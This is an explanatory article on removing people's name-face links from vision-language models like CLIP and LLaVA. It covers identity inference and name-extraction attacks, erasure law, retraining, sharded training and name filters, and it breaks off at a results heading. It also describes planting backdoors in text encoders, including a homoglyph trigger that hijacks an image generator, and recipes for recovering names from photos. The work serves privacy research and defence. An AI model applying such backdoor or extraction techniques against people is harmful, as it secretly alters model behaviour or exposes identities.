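# Removing named people from pretrained vision-language models by fine-tuning, compared with retraining and machine unlearning

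## How vision-language models come to link names with faces

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that learns to relate images and text from paired examples. Most of the pairs come from the web, where many photographs show people and many captions name them, so the model also learns to match names with faces. It does this well for an actor with thousands of pictures online, but less reliably for someone whose picture appears only a few times in the training data.

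Removing a named person from a vision-language model means changing the trained model so that it no longer connects the person's name with their face. The most direct method is to delete the person's pictures and captions from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this takes a great deal of computing. The two largest models in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) took 12 days on 256 graphics processors and 18 days on 592. Machine unlearning covers methods meant to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. Targeted fine-tuning briefly trains the finished model further to remove chosen people, and takes much less computing than retraining. It may erase the link between name and face or only make it harder to retrieve, and telling which has happened requires knowing where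 in the model the link is and how to measure it.

### CLIP and its embeddings

Most research on the subject uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford and colleagues built at OpenAI. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so a photograph and a sentence become directly comparable. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

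cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries of u and v, and ‖u‖ is the length of u as an arrow. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, which they collected by searching for text containing any of 500,000 terms and taking up to 20,000 pairs per term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Those articles include biographies, so the search terms very probably included the names of famous people.

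The training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling right pairs from wrong ones. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, N × N values in all. The N values on the diagonal belong to the true pairs and should rise; the other N² − N should fall. For image i the quantity to minimise is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(t · s_ii) / Σ_j exp(t · s_ij) ]

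where s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, and t is a scale factor that the model learns along the way. The same formula applies to each caption against all images, and the training averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every photo competed against 32,767 wrong captions at once.

This procedure treats people like any other subject. But suppose a batch contains several photos of actresses on red carpets, with captions that are nearly interchangeable except for the names. Training can then lower the loss further only by moving each face's embedding towards the embedding of the right name. Over many batches, this links each face to its name.

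Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training examples. CLIP multiplies the similarities by the scale factor, which training caps at 100, and converts them into probabilities. At that cap, a difference of 0.05 in similarity makes one caption about 150 times as probable as another, so small shifts in an embedding can change the answer. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of objects, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly.

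The categories can also be names. Radford and colleagues tested this on about 8,000 photos from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. CLIP chose the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. Random guessing among 2,000 names would be right 0.05% of the time. They noted that dedicated face-recognition products did better, but CLIP had no training for the task beyond its general training on captions.

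### Models that answer in sentences

CLIP only scores how well an image and a text match. A generative vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates an answer, usually using a CLIP-style encoder to process the image. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which shows this structure in its simplest form. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features. A single trainable matrix converts those features into vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processes them and the question as one sequence.

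Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the matrix connecting the image encoder to the language model, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 generated conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. The image encoder, which came from CLIP, stayed frozen in both stages, so LLaVA encodes faces exactly as CLIP does.

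LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder. Its language model, Vicuna, produces the names, so editing only CLIP's text encoder cannot change LLaVA's answers. The captions for the first training stage came from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a dataset whose makers had replaced personal names with general words such as "actor". Any ability LLaVA has to name faces must therefore come mostly from what CLIP and Vicuna had each learned before Liu and colleagues joined them.

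Newer models have the same three parts but are trained differently. Many now use SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that replaces the softmax loss of contrastive training with a sigmoid loss (*Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy*, 2026). Qwen3-VL, described in the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), combines a SigLIP-2 encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. Its developers also began by training only the connecting network, but then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion tokens of text and images. In such a model, the link between a name and a face may be spread over all three parts. Freezing the encoder is still common in research. For *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models from 70 image encoders and three language models, and kept the image encoder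 frozen in every one.

### The identity inference attack

CelebA accuracy shows that CLIP can name celebrities on average, but somebody handling a removal request needs to know whether the model can identify one particular person. The usual test is the identity inference attack (IDIA). *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to find out whether a model's training data included pictures of a given person with their name attached. The tester needs only the model's similarity scores.

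1. The tester collects photos of the person and a long list of candidate names, one of which is the right one.
2. The tester writes a set of prompt templates, such as "a photo of X" or "X at a gala", and fills each template with every candidate name.
3. For each photo and each template, the model picks the name whose caption is most similar to the photo.
4. Within each template, the name that the most photos received wins.
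5. The tester counts the templates that the right name won. If the count reaches a threshold, the verdict is that the person was in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues set the threshold at one.

An invented example, far smaller than a real test, shows how the votes work. It uses five photos of Nora Whitfield, four candidate names including hers, and three templates.

| Template | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Winner |
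|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of X | Carver | Whitfield | Carver | Moss | Carver | Carver |
| X at a gala | Whitfield | Whitfield | Carver | Moss | Dalby | Whitfield |
| a person named X | Moss | Carver | Moss | Whitfield | Moss | Moss |

The correct name wins in one of the three templates, where the model predicts it for only two of the five photos. This counts as a hit if the threshold is one template, but not if it is two.

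The real test is much harder to pass than a threshold of one suggests. Hintersdorf and colleagues used 21 templates, up to 30 photos per person and 1,000 names, which they made by combining common American first names and surnames. They argue that a model that had not linked the name with the face would pick the right name for a given photo once in a thousand tries, so it would almost never do so across many photos by chance. This assumes that the photos are independent, which is not quite true because they all show the same person. A name that merely suits the person's apparent sex or origin could be chosen repeatedly. The test's false alarm rate should therefore be measured on people who were absent from the training data.

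Hintersdorf and colleagues first tested three CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. People whose names were missing from its captions proved hard to find. The captions included the names of all 507 actors in a first search, and ten of 18 European actors who were less likely to appear on English-language websites. After the researchers excluded anyone with 300 or more appearances, they had 144 people whose names were in the data and eight whose names were not. With 30 photos per person, the test detected more than 69% of the 144 on each model and wrongly flagged none of the eight.

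The test wrongly flagged none of the eight absent people, but eight is too few to support much confidence in that result. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of absent people would still clear all eight about one time in seventeen. The detection rate is also uncertain, because a name in a caption does not guarantee that the person's face is in the picture. Some of the people the test missed may not have been in the pictures at all.

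The second experiment is therefore stronger evidence. Hintersdorf and colleagues took CC3M, a dataset of 2.8 million image-caption pairs with anonymised captions, and used face recognition to choose 200 actors who hardly appeared in it. They added captioned photos of 100 of them and kept the other 100 out as a control. They then trained 18 models from scratch, using three image encoder designs and giving each added person 75, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1 photos. At 75 photos, the test identified over 95% of the added people and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. The models learned the names and faces even though they were weak by general standards, with 14% to 21% accuracy on ImageNet.

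The test detected fewer people when the training data contained fewer photos of each person. With ten photos per person, it still detected about two people in three. With a single photo per person among 2.8 million pairs, it detected 24.9% on one of the designs and a similar share on the others. On the largest LAION-400M model, it detected about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times, or in at most one of every eight million pictures.

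For someone checking a removal, a positive result is good evidence that the model links the name with the face, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the link is absent. Models that nobody had edited also gave negative results for three quarters of the people with a single training photo. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that using more test photos of each person improved the results, up to about 20 photos. When Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran the attack with only three test photos per person in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, it identified roughly 40% of the people in the training data. That figure hardly changed between people with one training photo and people with 75, which conflicts with the steep rise that Hintersdorf and colleagues measured and is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

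Hintersdorf and colleagues proposed the attack partly to help people prove that a company used their pictures. They also named unlearning as the natural next step, and several of them later attempted it by planting a backdoor in the text encoder.

### Names from photos alone

The identity inference attack requires the attacker to know the person's name. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, Webster and Furon instead tried to recover the name from photos of a stranger.

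Webster and Furon first repeated the original attack on a harder set of people. Hintersdorf and colleagues had used actors, most of them white and American. Webster and Furon used VGGFace2, a collection of photos of about 8,000 people, roughly a quarter of them non-white. Around 7,000 of the names appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-caption pairs. The other 1,000 or so did not, and those people counted as absent. When the threshold was set to give false alarms for 1% of the absent people, the attack found 45% to 55% of those present, depending on the model. At 0.25%, it found only 14% to 21%, but this result is less reliable because the threshold depends on two or three false alarms among a thousand people.

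Webster and Furon suspect that the list of wrong names can let a model choose correctly without any memory of the face, because only one name on the list may fit the person's apparent origin. They replaced the thousand common names with about a million names of living people from the English Wikipedia, and used one template and ten photos per person. Detection at the strict setting rose on all four models, to between 25% and 36%. For a trustworthy verdict, a tester should therefore use many wrong names that would suit the person equally well.

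To extract a name, the program counts how often each name on the list ranks first across a set of photos of one person. It accepts the most frequent name only if that name is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise gives no answer. This works because a face that the model has learned tends to produce one dominant name and many rare ones, whereas wrong answers usually have close rivals, often people who share a first name or surname. On the most exposed model, the method recovered the names of about a third of the people, with 99.5% of its answers correct. With ten photos per person instead of several hundred, the share fell to 19%. Results varied widely between models, and model size did not explain the differences. On one of the larger models, the method recovered fewer than 1% of the names at 99.5% precision, but 39% when Webster and Furon allowed one answer in twenty to be wrong.

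The right name had to be on the list, as in the original attack, but this condition is easy to meet with a million entries. Webster and Furon also found that several commercial generative models could still produce many of the names, even though their providers forbid naming people from photos. A model's refusal to name someone therefore doesn't indicate that it lacks the link between name and face.

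In their last experiment, Webster and Furon extracted names from models trained on DataComp, another web-scale dataset, even though its makers had blurred the faces to protect privacy. On one of these models they recovered 36% of the names, at 95% precision, from ordinary photos with a margin around the head. When they cropped the photos tightly to the face, this fell to 2%, so the model had relied heavily on what surrounds the face. For a model trained without blurring, the same crop caused a smaller drop, from 45% to 26%. Heavily blurring the faces in the test photos brought both models close to zero. These models therefore recognise people partly by their hair, clothes or setting, and a test of removal that uses only tight crops can miss that part.

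Both attacks require showing the model photos of the person, which an outside auditor may not have or may not be allowed to use. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) needs only the person's name. It adjusts random images until CLIP matches them to the name, then checks whether the result differs from what meaningless strings of characters produce. Cheng and colleagues developed the idea further and found 97% to 99% of the people in the training data on CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder. On a vision transformer, the type of encoder LLaVA uses, they found only about 64%.

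### Famous people and private people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns celebrities. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that the test needs many photos of each person and that experimenting on private individuals could itself violate their privacy. Most removal requests would presumably come from private people, but none of these works includes data on who sends them.

Famous people have many captioned photos online, and training may add to this imbalance. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes sampling prominent entities more heavily than obscure ones, although the categories it lists, such as animals and landmarks, do not mention people. A famous name also tends to refer to one person, so Hintersdorf and colleagues could search captions for an actor's name and assume that the matches referred to the actor. The same search for a common name returns many different people, and an edit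 that breaks the link between that name and one person's face may affect everyone who shares the name.

The CC3M experiment comes closest to the case of a private person. Its subjects were actors, but the training data contained only the photos of them that the researchers had added, so an actor with one photo was in roughly the same position as a private person with one photo. One in four of these actors was still recognisable. Radford and colleagues expected the number of photos needed to keep falling as models grow more powerful. Hintersdorf and colleagues found some support for this on LAION-400M, where more people could be identified from larger models, but model size made no difference on CC3M.

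The identity inference attack may miss a person with few pictures online even when the model can recognise them, both before and after removal. Researchers who work on generative models often avoid this problem by training a model on fictitious people, but it remains for real private individuals.

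## What a removal request asks for and the ways to answer it

Suppose Nora Whitfield, the invented person from the earlier example, is a physiotherapist, and a local newspaper's website shows twelve photos of her with her name in each caption. A company collected these photos and captions, trained a CLIP model on them along with millions of other image-caption pairs, and built a chat service on the model's image encoder. She asks the company to remove her. Her request could mean four different things, and the company can do any one of them without doing the others.

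The company could delete her records from the dataset. The finished model runs without the dataset, so the deletion affects only models that the company trains later. An identity inference attack on the finished model still picks out her name, and the chat service still names her from a photo.

Removing the influence of her records on the weights is a different task. The company could train a new model on a copy of the dataset without the twelve pairs and still keep the original dataset, including her photos, on its servers. The new model would be free of the twelve records' influence, but it might still connect her name with her face if other photos of her are captioned "N. Whitfield" and the company searched only for her full name.

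The company could instead fine-tune its models until neither connects her face with her name. Her photos would stay in the dataset, and the weights would keep other traces of them, such as the look of the clinic where the newspaper photographed her. The chat service may also still give her name when a user asks in writing who runs that clinic, because answering doesn't depend on recognizing her face.

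Finally, it could filter "Nora Whitfield" out of every answer the service gives. This would leave the dataset and the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the CLIP model could still match her photo to her name.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter goal than any of these. Under this goal, a model has forgotten a person only when nobody can use it to look up, connect or piece together information about them from text, images or relationships. The paper derives the goal from European and Californian privacy law, but the official texts are less definite about what a company must do to a trained model.

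### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to erasure. They can require a controller, the organisation responsible for processing their personal data, to erase it "without undue delay".

The right applies only on certain grounds. Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, where the Spanish tax agency reproduces the article, begins with data that are no longer necessary for their original purpose, withdrawn consent, and an objection by the person. Nora never gave consent, so she has none to withdraw. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that allows processing without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the company's. She can object to this under Article 21, giving reasons from her particular situation.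 The company must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. She can also ask for erasure if the company processed her data unlawfully.

*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions for processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, legal obligations, public tasks, public health, archiving, research, statistics or legal claims. The exception for expression and information would presumably weigh more heavily against a request from a head of government than against one from a physiotherapist.

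A dataset that pairs her photos with her name contains personal data. It is harder to settle whether the trained weights also contain it, and Article 17 applies to the model only if they do. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) describes the law as requiring deletion from the trained model as well as the dataset once somebody withdraws consent. The main official text on the question, the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, takes a more conditional view. The Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national data protection authorities, adopted it in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

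According to the board, a model that stores only numbers is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters and somebody may be able to extract them. A model designed to supply personal data from its training can never count as anonymous. Authorities have to decide case by case for any other model. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone will extract personal data directly from the model or obtain them by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, which depends on cost, available technology and who has access. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

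The opinion does not discuss CLIP, but its test fits the experiments on CLIP well. Webster and Furon extracted so many names from the most exposed model that the chance of obtaining personal data from it would be hard to call insignificant. The standard applies to each person, so a good average result across many people would not help the company if Nora remained easy to identify.

If the model does contain her data, the opinion doesn't prescribe how to remove it. The board mentions unlearning among voluntary safeguards. For example, a company that relies on legitimate interest might let people report that a model has memorised their data, then try unlearning techniques in response. The board also lists output filters and "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". These safeguards can help a company show that its interests do not override those of the people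 in its data, but the board does not state that using them satisfies a request under Article 17.

Where a company trained its model unlawfully, authorities may fine it or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. To judge proportionality, they may consider whether retraining would repair the fault, how serious the infringement was, and what is technically and financially feasible. A cheap and convincing way to remove one person from a model could therefore spare a company from deleting it.

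### Proposed changes and California

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The amendments are not law yet. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position, probably in February 2027 according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German article on the Council's text. The institutions will then negotiate.

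The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would significantly narrow the concept. The Council has kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. If Parliament agrees, the board's reasoning about weights will still be based on the current definition.

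A new Article 88bis would expressly allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or run AI. Nora's right to object would then matter more. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis of the Commission's proposal, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes an unconditional right to opt out. KIberblick's account of the Council's version mentions only the ordinary objection under Article 21, which a company can refuse on compelling grounds. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that Article 21 would apply anyway, so repeating it adds no protection.

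The package also covers special categories of data, such as health data, that accidentally end up in training sets. Under the Commission's draft, reproduced by the dentists' association CED (2026), a company that finds such data in its dataset or model must remove them. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", the company must at least keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. KIberblick says the Council's exception covers cases where deletion is technically impossible. Either exception would let a company stop a model from revealing the data instead of removing them from the weights. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes critics' complaint that there is little practical guidance on erasing sensitive data from a trained model, which makes it hard to tell when the exception would apply.

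It is unclear whether this clause would cover Nora's face. The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when it is processed to uniquely identify a person, but the company trained a general model that happens to recognise her.

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, passed in 2025, sets procedural rules for enforcing the GDPR across borders but does not change the right to erasure. EUR-Lex lists the regulation in *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*.

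California's deletion right is narrower in one respect, because section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act covers only personal information that a business collected from the consumer making the request. The company took Nora's photos from a newspaper's website, so the section may not cover them. The act also excludes much publicly available information. However, the Californian text is more explicit than the European one about trained models. Under an amendment that took effect in January 2025, the formats in which personal information can exist include AI systems that can output it.

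### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning researchers usually define success by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on everything except the records to be removed. Those records, here Nora's twelve pairs, are the forget set, and the rest of the data is the retain set.

Training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The reference is therefore a whole range of possible models, some more probable than others. Exact unlearning means that the edited model's weights follow the same probability distribution as a retrained model's. Approximate unlearning permits a limited difference, which a number ε (epsilon) expresses. In the usual notation, the definition that Hintersdorf and colleagues give is:

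e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(D, F, A(D)) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

D is the full dataset and F is the forget set. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖F) is a model trained without F. U is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the original model. The inequality must hold for every set T of possible weights, so no kind of model may be much more or less likely to come out of unlearning than out of retraining. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, which is exact unlearning. At ε = 0.1 they differ by at most about 11%. At ε = 5 one can be 148 times the other, which is a weak guarantee.

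The definition is powerful because T can be any set of weights. Suppose T is all the weights with which an identity inference attack would find Nora. If one in a hundred retrained models falls into that set by chance, then at ε = 1 the definition allows fewer than three in a hundred edited models to do so. The same limit applies to every other test of the weights, including tests not yet invented. Running attacks on the finished model cannot provide this assurance because, as the EDPB points out, passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

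However, the inequality describes a procedure, so nobody can confirm it by examining one finished model. Thudi and colleagues raised a theoretical objection, summarised by Hintersdorf and colleagues, to retraining once and treating closeness between the edited and retrained weights as evidence. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce weights that are as similar as one likes, because each training step depends on the data only through the direction in which a batch pushes the weights. Batches of quite different examples can push them in nearly the same direction, so a long series of such batches can produce nearly the same weights.

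An auditor cannot prove whether the company used Nora's photos by showing that its model's weights closely match those of a model trained with or without them. To establish which data went into a model, an auditor has to examine how the company made it, including the dataset versions, training code and logs, and needs some reason to trust this material. The EDPB likewise expects companies to document their measures and tests. If an authority cannot confirm from this documentation that the measures worked, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

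If a model picks Nora's name for photo after photo, it connects her name with her face, whatever dataset it was trained on, so Thudi and colleagues' argument does not weaken a positive result from an attack. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite that argument as their reason for judging success by privacy attacks instead of by similarity of weights. An attack can show whether the model still connects her name with her face, but a failed attack does not show that her photos have stopped influencing the weights.

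### Retraining and sharded training

Retraining without the forget set is exact unlearning by definition. It needs the original dataset, a reliable way of finding every record of the person, and as much computing as the first training run, so a company can hardly retrain for each request. It could collect requests and apply them all to its next model, but Nora would stay in the current one for months. The EDPB suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it. If someone objects during that time, the company only has to delete their records, because no model has been trained on them yet.

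SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces the retraining needed by preparing for removals in advance. The developer divides the dataset into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. The developer trains each model on its shard in slices, saving the weights after each one. When somebody asks for a record's removal, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the last weights saved before that record was used. The removal is still exact, because none of the remaining weights were trained on the deleted record.

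The saving shrinks when a request concerns a person instead of a single record. With 20 shards, removing one photo means retraining at most one model in 20. If the company assigned Nora's twelve photos to shards at random, they would fall into about nine shards on average, and the company would have to retrain nearly half the system. Putting all of a person's photos in the same shard would avoid this, but the company would have to identify everybody in the dataset before training.

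Hintersdorf and colleagues object mainly to SISA's storage requirements, since the developer must keep all the shards and models. Saved intermediate weights take up more space. Splitting CLIP's training data into 20 shards would also mean that each model trains on 20 million pairs instead of 400 million. SISA was designed for classifiers, whose votes are easy to combine, whereas CLIP produces embeddings. Separately trained encoders arrange their embeddings differently, so averaging them makes no sense, and a generative model such as LLaVA needs the features of one particular encoder. Most importantly, SISA can't be applied to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

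### Certified removal

Certified removal changes the trained weights directly, with a proof that the result satisfies an inequality like the one above. It works for simple models such as logistic regression, where training finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface. Deleting a few records shifts that point slightly. The method estimates the shift from the surface's slope and curvature and moves the weights accordingly. The surface's shape limits the small error that remains, and random noise added during training hides it.

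A neural network's error surface has many valleys. Training without the deleted records could have ended in a different one, so no similar limit on the error is available. The calculation also becomes enormous, because the full table of curvatures for a network with 100 million weights has 10 quadrillion entries. Hintersdorf and colleagues report that the methods with formal guarantees apply to models such as linear and logistic regression. They also cite work by Kurmanji and colleagues, which found that such methods perform poorly and do not scale. They call a guarantee for fast methods like their own a valuable goal for future work.

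### Targeted fine-tuning

Targeted fine-tuning tries to break the link between a person's name and face, without proof of removal. Hintersdorf and colleagues needed only a few minutes per edit and none of the original training data. To edit a text encoder they needed the person's name, and to edit an image encoder they needed about 30 photos of the person's face. Not needing the training data is a large practical advantage, because a company that downloaded its CLIP model may never have had it. But before the company can edit the image encoder, the person must let it use more photos of them, unless it already has enough.

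Hintersdorf and colleagues' method plants a backdoor, which trains the model to respond to a trigger, here the person's name or face, with a neutral embedding such as that of "human". They consider this closest to approximate unlearning, but it doesn't meet the formal definition. If T is the set of all weights that turn the name "Nora Whitfield" into the embedding of "human", nearly every successfully edited model is in T. A model retrained without her photos almost never would be, because it would treat her name like any other unfamiliar name. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore far too large to meet the definition.

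Retraining removes the listed records and whatever the model learned from them, while the backdoor is meant to work on any photo of the person, including photos that were never in the training data. If the company missed the photos captioned "N. Whitfield", retraining would leave that link in place, but a successful edit of the image encoder would break it. The edit may be the better answer for somebody who mainly worries that strangers can look up her name from a snapshot, even though it removes none of her records.

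### Name filters

The simplest option is to leave the model unchanged and filter the name from its questions or answers. A program checks each one against a list of names and removes any that appear. A company can add a name to the list in seconds and delete it if the request turns out to be mistaken.

A company can keep the list secret on its own servers. If it distributes the model, it has to include the filter, and Hintersdorf and colleagues object that the list then exposes the people who asked for privacy. Storing the names in scrambled form, as websites store passwords, would not help much. Names are easy to guess, so an attacker could take the million names that Webster and Furon took from Wikipedia, scramble them in the same way, and look for matches. Anyone who receives both the model and the filter can also switch the filter off. Even when the list is secret, a user can try a name,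 notice that the service never prints it, and infer that it may be on the list.

A filter matches spelling, so it misses "N. Whitfield" and "the physiotherapist Whitfield" unless somebody adds them, and it also blocks every other Nora Whitfield. It can do little with a CLIP model, which returns embeddings instead of sentences. The EDPB notes that such measures may lower the chance of obtaining personal data through queries without affecting direct extraction by somebody with access to the model. A filter can therefore be a reasonable first response for a chat service that keeps its weights private, but it offers almost no protection once the weights are public.

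## Removing a name from the text encoder

*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, by Hintersdorf and colleagues, replaces a name by changing the text encoder's weights, unlike a name filter. After a few minutes of fine-tuning, CLIP's text encoder gives "a photo of Nora Whitfield" almost the same embedding as "a photo of human". The caption then matches a photo of her about as well as it matches a photo of anyone else.

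The technique began as an attack. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered the text encoder of an image generator so that a single character in the prompt, such as a Cyrillic "o" that looks the same as the Latin letter, changed the whole picture. Planting such a backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. They pointed out that the same procedure could make an encoder forget people's names or words connected with nudity, and then turned it into a privacy method with Daniel Neider. Hintersdorf and colleagues presented the version for text encoders at a workshop in 2023 and extended it to faces in their 2024 paper at the ECAI conference.

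### Teacher, student and trigger captions

The procedure starts with two identical copies of the text encoder. One copy, the teacher, keeps its original weights and supplies the target embeddings. Training changes the other copy, the student, which then replaces the original encoder.

Training uses ordinary captions and trigger captions. The ordinary captions can be any varied English text without sensitive information. Hintersdorf and colleagues took theirs from LAION-Aesthetics, a public collection of web images and captions. To make a trigger caption, the program takes a caption from the same collection and replaces a random word with the name. "A boat on a lake" might become "A boat Nora Whitfield a lake". Trigger captions are often ungrammatical, but together they put the name in many positions and next to many subjects.

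For each trigger caption, the teacher embeds the same sentence with a neutral term in place of the name, here "A boat human a lake". This embedding is the student's target. It still encodes the boat and the lake, so the student learns to replace only the name. If the target were the embedding of "human" alone, the student would learn to ignore everything else in captions that mention Nora Whitfield, and a search for "Nora Whitfield on a boat" would return people without boats.

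### The loss

Training searches for the student weights that give the lowest value of

L = − (1/|C|) Σ_{x in C} cos(M(x), M̃(x)) − α · (1/|Z|) Σ_{x in Z} cos(Δ_x, M̃(x)) + β · ‖θ̃ − θ‖

M is the teacher, with weights θ, and M̃ is the student, with weights θ̃, so ‖θ̃ − θ‖ is the distance the weights have moved. C is a batch of ordinary captions, Z is a batch of trigger captions, and Δ_x is the target embedding for trigger caption x. The numbers α and β set how much the trigger captions and the distance count, respectively.

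The sum over ordinary captions keeps the student useful. Without it, the loss would not penalize a student that reached the targets crudely, for example by treating every personal name as "human".

The sum over trigger captions trains the backdoor into the student. Without it, an exact copy of the teacher would minimize the loss, because its outputs on ordinary captions would already match the teacher's.

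The distance term, which the paper calls weight regularisation, is meant to keep the student close to the teacher on text outside the training sample. A student whose weights have moved far could match the teacher's outputs on the ordinary captions in the sample and still encode other sentences differently. Struppek and colleagues' original attack had no such term.

The invented numbers below show how the terms work against each other when α = 0.6 and β = 0.01. The ordinary and trigger columns contain the average cosine similarities in the formula.

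| Student | Ordinary | Trigger | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | −1.00 − 0.36 + 0.00 = −1.36 |
| Narrow edit | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2 | −0.99 − 0.59 + 0.02 = −1.56 |
| Crude edit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 | −0.50 − 0.60 + 0.02 = −1.08 |
| Distant edit | 0.99 | 0.98 | 30 | −0.99 − 0.59 + 0.30 = −1.28 |

The narrow edit has the lowest loss. The crude edit removes the name completely but damages ordinary captions so badly that its loss is higher than the unchanged encoder's. The distant edit has the same similarities as the narrow one, but its loss is also higher than the unchanged encoder's because its weights moved 15 times as far. In an encoder with 37.8 million weights, a distance of 2 means a typical weight moved by about 0.0003.

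Setting α below 1 gives ordinary captions more weight than trigger captions in training. At 0.6, losing 0.01 of similarity on ordinary captions improves the objective only if similarity on trigger captions rises by more than about 0.017.

The edit defeats an identity inference attack by lowering the similarity between a person's photo and the caption with their name. Suppose a photo of Nora has a similarity of 0.31 with "a photo of Nora Whitfield", 0.27 with the highest-scoring wrong name and 0.22 with "a photo of human". Before the edit, the attack picks her name. Afterwards, her caption has nearly the same embedding as "a photo of human", so its similarity falls to about 0.22 and the attack picks the wrong name.

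### The recipe and its settings

For the text encoder of ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, Hintersdorf and colleagues' procedure is as follows.

1. Make two copies of the text encoder and fix the weights of one.
2. Draw 128 ordinary captions. Draw another 128 and replace a random word in each with a name that the edit should remove.
3. Let the teacher embed the ordinary captions and the neutral versions of the trigger captions. Let the student embed the ordinary captions and the trigger captions.
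4. Compute the loss with α = 0.6 and β = 0.01, and adjust the student's weights with AdamW, a standard training algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 400 steps. Start with a learning rate of 0.0001 and halve it after 200 and 300 steps.
6. Put the student in the place of the original text encoder.

The batch size was the same in all the experiments, so when one name is removed, it appears in all 128 trigger captions of a step, and when 64 are removed, each appears in about two. This is probably why an extra name added only about 0.07 seconds to the run time.

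For the larger text encoder of ViT-L/14, which has 85 million weights, they lowered β to 0.005 and kept the other settings the same. They don't explain the change, but if each weight moves by the same amount, the total distance is greater in a larger encoder, so the same β would restrain it more.

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested five neutral terms, "human", "person", "adult", "actor" and "child", removing 64 names at once with each. The attack failed every time and accuracy hardly varied, even with "child", which was wrong because all the people were adults. But these measurements don't cover what happens when somebody uses a removed name. An image search for an adult whose name now means "child" would presumably return children, so a company should choose a term that is accurate but reveals little about the person.

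### Results on CLIP

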